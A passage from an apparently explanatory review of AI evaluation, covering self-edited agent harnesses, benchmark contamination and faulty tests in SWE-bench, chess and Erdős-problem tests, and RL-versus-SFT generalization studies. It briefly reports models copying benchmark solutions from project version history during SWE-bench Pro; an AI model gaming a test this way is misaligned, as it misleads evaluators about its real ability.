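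When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested their method in stages, gains on the practice tasks did not always carry over to the held-out tasks. With the gate alone, the harness scored 62.0% on the practice tasks and 58.4% on the held-out ones. Adding feedback from the model about where the harness had hindered it raised the practice score to 66.0% but lowered the held-out score to 55.8%. A final step that combined useful edits and discarded redundant ones raised the held-out score to 60.4% without changing the practice score.

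The held-out bugs are new, but they come from the same twelve software projects as the practice bugs, and nearly half come from one project, Django. The result is therefore good evidence that the harness isn't overfitted to the practice bugs, but weaker evidence that it would help with other kinds of work. Some of the gain carried over to another model without further changes to the harness, which raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on the held-out bugs from 70.2% to 73.6%.

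DarwinX, from Salesforce, keeps a population of harnesses and combines the successful ones. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *DarwinX* that its score on the training tasks from TerminalWorld, a set of command-line tasks, rose to 100%. On 41 held-out tasks, it solved 28, up from 25. They acknowledge that a difference of three tasks is well within the range of chance.

On web tasks, the paper's evolved harness beat Browser Use, an existing harness, by about seven points. GPT-5.5 scored 93.0% on 1,260 real requests with the evolved harness and 86.1% with Browser Use. It scored only 43.5% with the starting harness, which was a poor one made by attaching a browser to a coding agent. The harness evolved on 300 artificial requests that concerned the same ten applications as the real ones, so the paper's claim that it gained general competence and not benchmark-specific patches is stronger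 than these results support.

*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) set a harder test by drawing practice tasks from five benchmarks and then also testing on five new ones not used for practice. The model started with a 49-line harness and edited it itself. GPT-5.6 Sol gained about 5 points on held-out tasks from the first five benchmarks and 12.5 on the new ones. Nearly all the gain on the new benchmarks came from BrowseComp-Plus, where the score rose from 34% to 90%. In the original harness, a broad search could return tens of millions of characters and crash the run, and the edited harness truncated long outputs. The average gain on the other four new benchmarks was 1.6 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

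The changes that carry over are mostly housekeeping. The models added limits on output and running time, a way to shorten the history, and a check that the work was finished. DarwinX's seven new skills for command-line tasks also checked results, and none added subject knowledge. Such changes help when the old harness was hindering the model, and do little otherwise.

Changes to the harness can also lower a model's score. GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model, finished 9.2 points below its starting score. Its harness shortened the history by deleting earlier messages, which in some tasks included the user's requests. Luna wrongly treated the resulting confusion as pointless repetition and cut the history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000. Compaction helped Sol on ARC-AGI-3 because it preserved the important information, but a general feature like this can fail badly when that information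 is lost.

A harness can also change during a task. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes one that lets a model store memories, write reusable skills and revise its own prompt as it plays a game. Starting with no hand-made tools, the model got through the early to middle stages of Pokémon Red and Emerald. These improvements are closer to learning on the spot than to preparation, because nobody had worked on the game's problems in advance.

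### Telling memory from task knowledge

These experiments suggest a short procedure for judging a harness:

1. Read its prompts and code for anything that names a particular task, rule or answer. HarnessCompass has the model ask of each edit, "Would this still help a task from a library I have never seen?"
2. Find out which tasks the builders had seen and why they added each feature. A setting that was already in general use before the test appeared cannot contain knowledge of it.
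3. Run the same model with and without the harness on tasks the builders never saw, and use a competent existing harness as a further comparison. Then divide the gain on these tasks by the gain on the ones the builders worked with. A small share points to task knowledge.
4. Try a different kind of task. New items from the same benchmark can expose task-specific overfitting, but a harness with strategies for that whole type of item will pass. Fox and colleagues' use of NetHack is a better check.
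5. Remove the parts one at a time. If a plain record of past moves gives nearly the same score as the full harness, memory accounts for most of the gain.

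## Altered questions, leaked questions and questions with no known answer

Comparing harnesses cannot show whether the test questions were in a model's training data, because the model's training is the same in every harness. This problem, called contamination, affects ordinary benchmarks more than the ARC tests, because the ordinary benchmarks' questions are on public websites that developers collect as training text. Researchers look for contamination by changing the questions, searching for traces of them, and posing problems that nobody has solved.

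### Changing the question

If a model partly remembers the answers to a test, rather than working them all out, its score should drop on new questions of equal difficulty. Two studies from 2024 tested this with GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic word problems.

GSM1k is a set of roughly 1,200 new problems that the data company Scale AI had people write to match the older GSM8K problems in the number of steps, the size of the answers and how often people got them right. Some model families scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time scored hardly any lower. The models that could best predict the text of the old problems also tended to drop more, which suggests that they had been trained on some of them.

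The second, Apple's GSM-Symbolic, turned 100 of the old problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. Many models scored a few points lower on these, and the strongest lost very little. Scores fell much further when the researchers added an irrelevant remark. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit small. Their size doesn't affect the count, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Some models subtracted the five and answered 185.

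Those models probably learned to use every number in a question because nearly every number in a school problem is needed. They weren't reciting a stored answer. A model can rely on the familiar form of a type of question without having memorised any single example.

An altered question can also be harder than the original. Larger numbers make the arithmetic longer, and an irrelevant remark tests careful reading as well as maths. GSM1k's difficulty matching was meant to prevent this. Without that step, researchers may attribute a lower score to memorisation of the original questions when the altered ones are just harder.

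### Chess positions, familiar and strange

The best models now get nearly all school arithmetic right, which leaves little room for a drop. Chess is harder for them, and a researcher can estimate how familiar a position is without seeing the training data. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested models on 1,500 positions, 500 in each of three groups:

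- Known openings, which had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of more than 2.7 million games between strong players.
- Positions reached by ten random legal moves on each side, and absent from the database. They still look somewhat like ordinary chess.
- Positions made by putting the kings and up to ten other pieces a side on random squares. Most could hardly arise in a real game.

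Each model received the position as a line of text and had to name the best move. The chess program Stockfish then measured how much the move worsened the player's position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A move that loses fewer than 10 centipawns is about as good as Stockfish's own choice, and one that loses well over 100 is a blunder. An illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000, the maximum.

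| Average loss in centipawns | Known openings | After random moves | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, lowest reasoning | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning off | 35 | 434 | 830 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 51 | 493 | 846 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 12 | 72 | 299 |

(Four of the GPT-5 figures follow by arithmetic from the paper's averages and percentage changes.)

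Illegal moves account for much of the loss. Gemini proposed an illegal move in 0.2% of the known openings and 51.6% of the random placements, and Claude did so in 2.2% and 72.0%. The older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o showed the same pattern but performed worse. Even when Pleiss and colleagues excluded illegal moves, no GPT model without substantial reasoning did better on the random placements than a player choosing legal moves at random.

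In one of these, White is in check and has a pawn one step from becoming a queen. The right move is to move the king out of check, after which Black cannot stop the pawn. GPT-3.5 promoted the pawn, which is illegal because it leaves the king in check. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning also failed to respond to the check. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning and the random player both made the same legal capture, which got White out of check but gave up the win.

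Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their best evidence, because the rules are the same in every position and a player who knows them should not break them more often on a strange board. This is a good argument, but the rules may be harder to apply on a strange board. With pieces scattered at random, the side to move is probably in check more often, when most moves are illegal. The models also had to reconstruct the board from a line of letters and digits, and a model that gets the position wrong can make illegal moves even if it has learned the rules. Pleiss and colleagues did not test other ways of presenting the board.

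Claude's figure also includes unfinished answers, which were counted as illegal moves. The researchers limited Claude's answers to 1,024 tokens, and in 200 of the 500 random placements it started reasoning in plain text, against instructions, and reached the limit. Without these cases, its illegal-move rate is 54.3%, still far above its 2.2% on known openings.

The paper's conclusions about reasoning are weaker. With moderate reasoning, the gap between GPT-5's loss on random placements and its loss on known openings shrank from about 795 centipawns to 287. The paper reports that the gap widened because it uses the ratio of the two losses, which rose from 16 to 25 as the loss on openings became tiny.

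Pleiss and colleagues also found that reasoning cut the loss by 22.5% per 1,000 tokens on known openings and only 3.8% on random placements, and inferred that reasoning mainly amplifies memory. But GPT-5 used about 17,000 tokens on each random placement, so even removing the loss entirely would have given a cut of only 5.9% per 1,000 tokens, well below the figure for openings.

The paper also reports diminishing returns across model generations. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the loss fell by 70% on known openings and by 6% on random placements. That comparison uses GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which leaves out much of what was new in GPT-5. Moderate reasoning cut its loss on random placements by 65%.

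Leela Chess Zero, a neural network that learned chess by playing against itself, lost an average of at most 54 centipawns in any group. It made no illegal moves because its software supplies only legal ones. Its results show that the strange positions were playable, and that a system prepared for a single game can cope with very unfamiliar situations within it.

### Looking for leaked questions

The most direct way to check for a leak is to search the training data for the test questions. Most companies keep their data secret, so outsiders use indirect methods. They search the web for the questions, since a model may have trained on anything there. They hide part of a question and ask the model to fill it in. They also reword questions and take a lower score as a sign that the model depended on the original wording.

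In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) tried all of these on MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects from anatomy to law. The six models they used, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B, were already old when they were tested, although the paper's title refers to frontier models.

The web search covered 513 questions, nine from each subject. It flagged a question if more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences appeared in the top search results along with the correct answer. It flagged 13.8% of all the questions and six of the nine in philosophy (66.7%). These questions were easy to find online, but the search doesn't show whether any model trained on them.

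The paper estimates that leaks raised scores on science and technology questions by 5.4 points. This figure is the accuracy multiplied by the share of flagged questions and by a fixed 0.4. Nobody measured how much better the models did on the flagged questions, so the estimate rests on an assumption about the effect of contamination and is not evidence of that effect.

For the rewording test, GPT-4o wrote two new versions of each of 100 other questions. The first paraphrased the question, and the second also replaced names with descriptions, so "Abraham Lincoln" might become "the president who issued the Emancipation Proclamation". The six models averaged 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the versions that also replaced names.

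This is some evidence that models rely on wording, but the indirect version also adds a step, because the model must work out who is meant. GPT-4o gained 8.9 points on the paraphrases, which may have suited it better than they suited the other models because it wrote them. The paper's two tables also give different averages for the original score, 61.5% by model and 66.0% by subject. Using the second average would make the drop 11.5 points instead of 7.0.

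Reddy M and Karmakar report that the largest drops, 19.8 points each in law and ethics, match the subjects with the most leaks, but the match is loose. They place ethics in the humanities, which had the lowest leak rate of any category in the web search. Mathematics fell by only 5.1 points, although science and technology had the highest leak rate.

The masking test used the same 513 questions. In one task, the researchers hid a wrong answer option, told the model which option was right, and asked for the missing text. In the other, they hid the longest significant word in the question. They counted a question as memorised if the model reproduced the exact missing word or at least half of the missing option. By this standard, the models had memorised an average of 72.5% of the questions.

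That number is much too high to be a rate of memorisation. Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia, and the visible options are Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne. A model that fills the gap with "Brisbane" may have seen the question, or it may have made a sensible guess. Missing words are even easier to guess, because language models are trained to predict words from their context. The paper compares its results with random guessing from a whole vocabulary. A fairer baseline would be the success rate on newly written questions of the same kind, which no model could have seen. Exact reproduction of a wrong option, which happened 14.2% of the time, is better evidence of memorisation.

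DeepSeek-R1's result shows how a fault in a test's set-up can look like a discovery. The model scored 29% on the original questions, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and reproduced no hidden word exactly. DeepSeek had reported a score of about 91% on MMLU. The paper attributes the result to "distributed memorization", meaning that the model stored the gist of the questions but not their wording. A simpler explanation is that the scoring program missed R1's answers because R1 writes out its reasoning first.

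### Leaked answers and faulty marking in coding tests

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software bugs used in some of the harness experiments, provides much stronger evidence of leaks, because models reproduced material they could hardly have guessed. A model sees the bug report and the unrepaired code, and its solution has to pass tests it cannot see. The bugs come from open-source projects, so the code and the original repairs are public.

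OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned three other models about each task for up to 15 turns to find out what they had memorized. Gemini 3 Flash received only one task's ID, django-11099, and responded that the software wrongly accepted usernames ending in a line break, then gave the exact change that had fixed this. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word from code that another fix had removed. GPT-5.2 reproduced a third fix from a fragment of the bug report.

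These examples prove that all three models were trained on some of the tasks. OpenAI does not report how many tasks the models remembered, so the examples cannot show how much of any score came from memory. A model that recalls a repair when prompted for it may also be able to work out that repair without relying on memory.

OpenAI also examined whether flawed tasks explained some of the remaining failures. Its engineers reviewed 138 tasks that its model o3 did not reliably solve in 64 attempts, and found that 59.4% had serious faults in the tests or the description. In one task, pylint-4551, the hidden tests call a function named `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions, so a programmer who fixed the bug correctly but chose another name would fail. In another, the tests check for three bugs that the original repair fixed, but the description mentions only one.

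The 59.4% applies only to tasks chosen because o3 struggled with them. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass those 82 honestly, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so a model stuck near 80% might have been much better at programming than its score suggested.

Leaks also help a model more when the tests are faulty. In django-14725, the tests require a setting called `edit_only` that the bug report does not specify. While reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had introduced a setting of that name around version 4.1, so it added the setting and passed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. An excellent programmer without this memory would have scored lower.

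Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". The flaws affect the previous section's comparisons of harnesses less than they affect the scores, because the model had memorized the same material and was graded by the same faulty tests with each harness.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder leaks. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Automated checks followed by a researcher's review found 27.4% of the 731 tasks broken, and a separate group of engineers found 34.1%. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%. OpenAI found some tests that rejected correct solutions and some that accepted incomplete ones.

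Leaks can also happen during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models had copied solutions from the projects' version history. Someone reading a model's commands could spot this copying, but searching the training data would not reveal it.

### Problems nobody had solved

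A model cannot have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore built a benchmark from open problems posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 open ones as the most interesting and difficult. He included only problems whose solution, if found by a human, would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

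The model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours, with no internet access or human help. It can consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

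One of the two, problem 74, concerns graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. Some graphs can be coloured with just two colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Erdős and two colleagues considered infinite graphs that come close to this, where removing a few lines from any piece with *n* points makes two colours enough. The permitted number of removals grows with *n*, but can grow extremely slowly. They suspected that, however slow the growth, some such graph would still need infinitely many colours. Astra disproved this by showing that three colours always suffice if the number grows slowly enough. Its proof removes lines in stages until two colours are enough, then puts them back while controlling where the third colour appears.

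Astra solved this problem in all six attempts that Epoch AI made, including some outside the official run. On a first reading, Adamczewski and Bloom thought the six proofs contained three distinct arguments. This variety fits a model working out an answer better than one repeating a stored text.

With larger budgets and varied set-ups, Astra solved three more of the 68 problems in at least one attempt. One was problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931 and called perhaps his first serious problem. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, and 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems produced no solution.

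The requirement to use Lean may hide some ability, because a model could find a correct argument and still score zero if it can't translate that argument into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an earlier Erdős problem that an OpenAI model had solved with an 18-page proof. Translating the proof into Lean took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on.

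Solutions have come quickly since. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page it updates by hand, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. The count includes any solver on any budget, so it is not one model's score. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI, which on 6 October published 722 papers by an unreleased model. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the model had solved at least 372 of about 4,000 problems it was given, or roughly 9%.

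These claims are less certain than the results from Epoch AI's own runs. Only 127 of the solved problems came with machine-checkable proofs, and OpenAI did not disclose which problems the model failed to solve. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) notes that the company soon withdrew three papers, none of which had Lean proofs. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, called such claims unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

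A problem listed as open may also have a forgotten solution. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that GPT-5 had found published solutions he had not known about. His website called a problem open if he knew of no solution. This risk is lower for famous problems because many specialists have searched the literature, which is a good reason for choosing the 68 as Bloom did.

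Known methods may be enough to solve even a truly open problem. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solutions often combine existing ideas, and that a small adjustment everyone had missed can solve a famous problem. Bloom says many earlier AI solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques, applied to obscure problems. He expects solutions to the 68 problems to contain important new ideas, but mathematicians have not yet studied them closely enough to judge.

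The two solutions in the official run are strong evidence against the claim that models can only reproduce answers they have been given. Neither Astra nor anyone at OpenAI had a proof to copy, so on this point the result meets Chollet's developer-aware standard. But proving theorems was a familiar kind of task, and mathematics is one of the fields for which developers can prepare a model most thoroughly. That preparation doesn't make the proofs less original, but it means they don't show how Astra would do on kinds of work it hadn't been trained for. Epoch AI's *AI in math* page ranks Astra first on mathematics benchmarks but behind Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering.

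### What a drop in score proves

When a model scores lower on altered questions that are as difficult as the originals, it was relying to some extent on the originals' familiar form. The size of the drop does not measure how much ability remains. In Reddy M and Karmakar's rewording test, Qwen3-235B lost 14.6 points on the indirect questions, tied for the largest drop, while GPT-4o lost none. Yet Qwen answered 68.8% of the indirect questions correctly, compared with 59.4% for GPT-4o. Someone choosing a model for unfamiliar questions should therefore compare scores on the altered version rather than the size of the drop.

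People also rely on familiar form. The psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon found in 1973 that chess masters remember real positions far better than beginners do, but lose most of this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. This does not show that masters cannot reason about chess. The models' illegal moves are a more serious failing, since masters rarely forget the rules. But the study of the models has no human results on the same 1,500 positions, so it cannot show how much more the models depend on familiarity than people do.

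A score that stays steady when questions are altered does not prove general ability either. A developer who trains a model on thousands of reworded or synthetic problems, as with the grid puzzles, can make it robust to the changes a tester is likely to try.

A test shows that a model lacks a general ability only if the model fails on several kinds of unfamiliar task, with fair marking and enough time to reason. In chess, for example, moderate reasoning removed nearly two-thirds of GPT-5's loss on random placements, but the remaining loss was still about 25 times its loss on known openings.

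## Training experiments: how far a learned skill carries over

Outsiders rarely know what a commercial model was trained on, so they cannot tell how much a test question differs from its training data. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model with public weights on material they choose, and testing it on other tasks before and after. They don't control what the model learned in pre-training, but they can attribute the change in its results to the training they added.

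### One problem at five distances

In *The Generalization Spectrum*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, on 64 problems from the programming competition site Codeforces. They chose problems that the model usually failed but solved at least once in eight tries.

In one of them, a girl has to cross a maze two cells high and up to 100,000 cells long. Cells turn from ground to lava and back, one at a time, and after each change the program must report whether she can still get through. Searching the whole maze every time would be too slow. A fast program counts the pairs of lava cells that lie directly or diagonally opposite each other in the two rows. Only such pairs block the way, so she can get through if the count is zero.

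The researchers then tested the model at five distances from each training problem:

- D0, exact recall: the same maze problem, with the answer in Python, as in training.
- D1, changed format: the same problem, with the answer in C++.
- D2, changed story: a trolley has to travel along two parallel railway lines whose segments close and reopen. The inputs, outputs and solution are the same as for the maze.
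- D3, same family: a traveller wants to use as few buses as possible between cities joined by a branching road network. This is also a problem about routes, but it needs a different method.
- D4, unrelated: a randomly chosen problem. In this case, the program must determine whether adding a link to a branching network creates a path of an exact length.

The researchers compared four ways of teaching the model. For in-context learning, they put one training problem and its worked solution in the model's input. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trained to imitate worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own programs and earned a reward only for those that passed every test. In a variant of SFT, it trained to imitate its own earlier solutions that had passed.

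A method might do better on the other problems only because it memorised more of the training problems. The table therefore compares the trained models at points where each solved about 60% of the original problems.

| Share of attempts that succeeded | D0 | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any teaching | 26% | 24% | 29% | 24% | 22% |
| In-context learning, matching example | 65% | 57% | 63% | 17% | 10% |
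| In-context learning, random example | 21% | 17% | 21% | 6% | 10% |
| SFT on supplied solutions | 61% | 41% | 31% | 19% | 22% |
| SFT on the model's own correct solutions | 60% | 40% | 34% | 29% | 31% |
| Reinforcement learning | 60% | 54% | 38% | 33% | 35% |

In-context learning worked almost as well when the story changed. But at D3 and D4, where the example no longer contained the solution, the model did worse than with no example. Some of its failures at D2 occurred because it did not recognize that the example matched the problem. In a related test, its success rate rose from 64% to 72% when the researchers told it that the two problems had the same logic.

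SFT on supplied solutions lost nearly all its benefit when the problem's story changed. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.2 classify the failed attempts. On the original problems, SFT had cut the number of attempts that used the wrong kind of algorithm from 116 to 62. On the retold problems, it cut the number only from 177 to 172, while reinforcement learning cut it to 125. The SFT model had apparently linked the method to the maze rather than to the problem's structure. Copying Python solutions also made the model worse at writing C++. Averaged over training, 17.6% of its C++ programs failed to compile, compared with 5.5% with reinforcement learning.

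Reinforcement learning did better than SFT at every distance beyond D0. It gained 13 points on unrelated problems but only 9 on problems from the same family. If the model had learned methods for particular families, the same-family gain should have been larger. It more likely learned general habits, such as checking its code or finishing in time. SFT on the model's own solutions produced more than half of these gains, so part of reinforcement learning's advantage seems to come from training on the model's own work instead of someone else's.

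Adding hints to the practice problems sped up training but made the skill narrower. With hints, the model reached 60% on the practice problems in 60 to 70 steps instead of 170. It then scored 22–23% at D3 and 27–29% at D4, well below the model that had practised without hints.

The results at the far distances are less certain than those at the near ones. Each distance had only 64 problems, so a gap of a few points could be due to chance. When Zhang, Cheng and colleagues repeated the experiment with 256 training problems, reinforcement learning kept its lead at D1 and a smaller lead at D2, but all the methods scored similarly at D3 and D4.

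The experimenters also decided what counts as distant. A D2 problem has the same solution as the original, whereas a D3 problem may share only a label as broad as "graph theory". Transfer fades somewhere between these two levels, but the experiment cannot show where. The order of D3 and D4 is also debatable, because D4 problems were nearly as similar in wording to the originals as D3 problems were, and in the maze example both are about routes through a branching network.

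### Changing the rules after training

In an earlier experiment, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared training by imitation with training by reward. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model under one rule and tested it under another. In a card game, the model had to use arithmetic to make 24 from the values of four cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a street-navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to answer with "left" and "right". Each task had a text version and an image version.

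| Success under the new rule | Before | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text (per step) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images (per step) | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The slogan overstates the results, although their direction is the same in every row. After reinforcement learning, the model still failed 85% of the card games under the new rule. The drop to 1.3% in navigation may also be weak evidence about spatial skill, because a model that always answered "north" would fail nearly every step even if it could work out the route. Chu and colleagues also needed some SFT first, to make the model's output regular enough for reinforcement learning to work.

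*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) looks for the cause in the training data and proposes filtering the SFT examples to narrow the gap. That fits the programming results, where the source of the solutions made a large difference even with the same training method.

### Many attempts instead of one

A model that scores higher after reinforcement learning may have gained an ability, or it may just use an old one more often. The usual way to tell these apart is a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, then

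$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Suppose a test has two problems. Before reinforcement learning, a model solves one of them in 10% of attempts and the other in 2%. Afterwards it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. These invented numbers give the following averages:

| Attempts allowed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 10 | 42% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

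Training has made the model far more useful to someone who asks only once, but has also left it unable to find a solution that it occasionally found before.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning on maths, programming or visual problems. The trained versions solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths test, an original 32-billion-parameter model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

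With so many attempts, a model can reach the right number by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, the school arithmetic test. The base model had answered 25 of these problems correctly, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. Luck is also very unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass several tests.

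Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but doesn't extend their abilities beyond those of the base model. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written reasoning, did enable a model to solve problems its base model could not. On this view, new abilities have to come from pre-training or from a stronger model.

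The measure has a practical weakness, because one correct answer in 1,000 attempts doesn't help a user who can't tell which one it is. A rare success is much more useful when a program can check the answers, as in software or formal proofs.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Studies from 2026 mostly confirm that the gains come from using existing abilities better. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 publicly released models with their starting models, which all already wrote out long reasoning. Yang divided each gain into three parts: finishing an answer before the token limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the starting model had finished but got wrong in all eight attempts. The third part, the closest to new ability, added at most 2.1 percentage points on each of four sets of maths and physics problems. Yang also checked 144 physics problems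 that only the trained model had solved, and only about five still looked like new ability after sampling more answers or reading the reasoning.

The same comparison shows some carry-over from maths to physics. The models were trained almost entirely on maths, yet their finished physics answers were more reliable after training in all 16 cases where the starting model already had enough room to finish. The average gain was small, at about 3 points, and the two subjects share a lot of algebra.

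Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, traced most of a small Qwen model's gain from reinforcement learning to a small share of the tokens in its answers. The training had raised the model's success on 120 problems from AIME, an American maths competition, from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then had the original model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two disagreed. This replaced only about 4% of the tokens and raised the original model's success to 18.4%. Making the original model begin with "Alright", as the trained one did, alone raised its success to 13.2%.

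The untrained model could evidently do most of the reasoning once something steered it, but it did not steer itself. With the same opening word but its own first choice of token at the points of disagreement, it reached only 14.7%. Whether better steering counts as a new ability depends partly on how "new ability" is defined, but it is still an improvement, just as a chess player who already knows how every piece moves gets better by picking the right move more often.

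*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for easy problems. A small model got 29 GSM8K problems right only after reinforcement learning, but before that training it could solve all 29 at least once, given 64 attempts at each.

There is a mechanical reason to expect a limit. In GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training strengthens or weakens each attempt according to

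$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$ (1 for success, 0 for failure), $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward, $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If one attempt in eight succeeds, that attempt gets a value of about +2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4, so training favours whatever the successful attempt did. If all eight fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards on that problem.

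Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get past this by adding 20 worked solutions in each of three rounds, all to problems at or beyond the edge of what the model could do. Across five models, the average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The method clearly extends what a model can solve, but the new ideas may have come from the teacher that wrote the solutions. If so, the result supports Yue and colleagues' point about distillation.

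The strongest evidence on the other side comes from an experiment that also controlled the pre-training. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pre-trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language in which certain strings shrink to single letters. If "ae" shrinks to "c" and "bc" shrinks to "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". During pre-training, the model saw only single steps such as these. In reinforcement learning, it had to reduce long strings to a single target letter and was rewarded only for reaching it.

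Many of the problems were too long to solve one step at a time within the model's limit of 256 tokens. On the two hardest groups, the pre-trained model failed every problem even with 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had found shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a", and reused them on new problems. Because the researchers knew every rule of the language, they could verify that the shortcuts were valid and that none had appeared as a single step in pre-training.

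They then repeated the test with Qwen3-4B on logic circuits, after teaching it to remove one component at a time. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits within 16 attempts on four sets of 40 that were too long for this method. Before that training, it had rarely solved any, even in 1,024 attempts. It also correctly simplified "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" to X on seven of nine circuits, a step it had never needed in training. The simplification works because "Y exclusive-or Y" is always false.

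These results rule out the claim that reinforcement learning can never do more than repeat complete solutions the model could already find. But the problems were hard mainly because the ordinary solution didn't fit the token limit. With a higher limit, the untrained Qwen model might have solved many of the circuits slowly, since it solved 39 of the 40 that did fit. Yang would classify much of such a gain as finishing in time. The dispute between the two studies is therefore less about the facts than about whether a shorter route to the same answer counts as a new ability. A shorter route can be valuable, because a model may be unable to solve a long problem without it.

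Pre-training also determined which shortcuts were possible. The small model found them reliably only if it had seen many shrinking steps in a row during pre-training. A model that saw about as many of these steps scattered among others did much worse. Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning builds procedures from ingredients supplied by pre-training. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) likewise argues that practice on simple sub-tasks lets a model build complex reasoning it could not produce before.

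The base model's initial ability therefore matters. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the dispute unresolved and suggests that reinforcement learning sharpens skills where the model already succeeds but may produce new ones at the edge of its competence. For a task well beyond that edge, rewards alone give the model almost nothing to learn from, so someone has to provide easier steps or worked examples. In such cases the model does depend on preparation, though the preparation need not contain the final solution.

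### Can variety produce a general learner?

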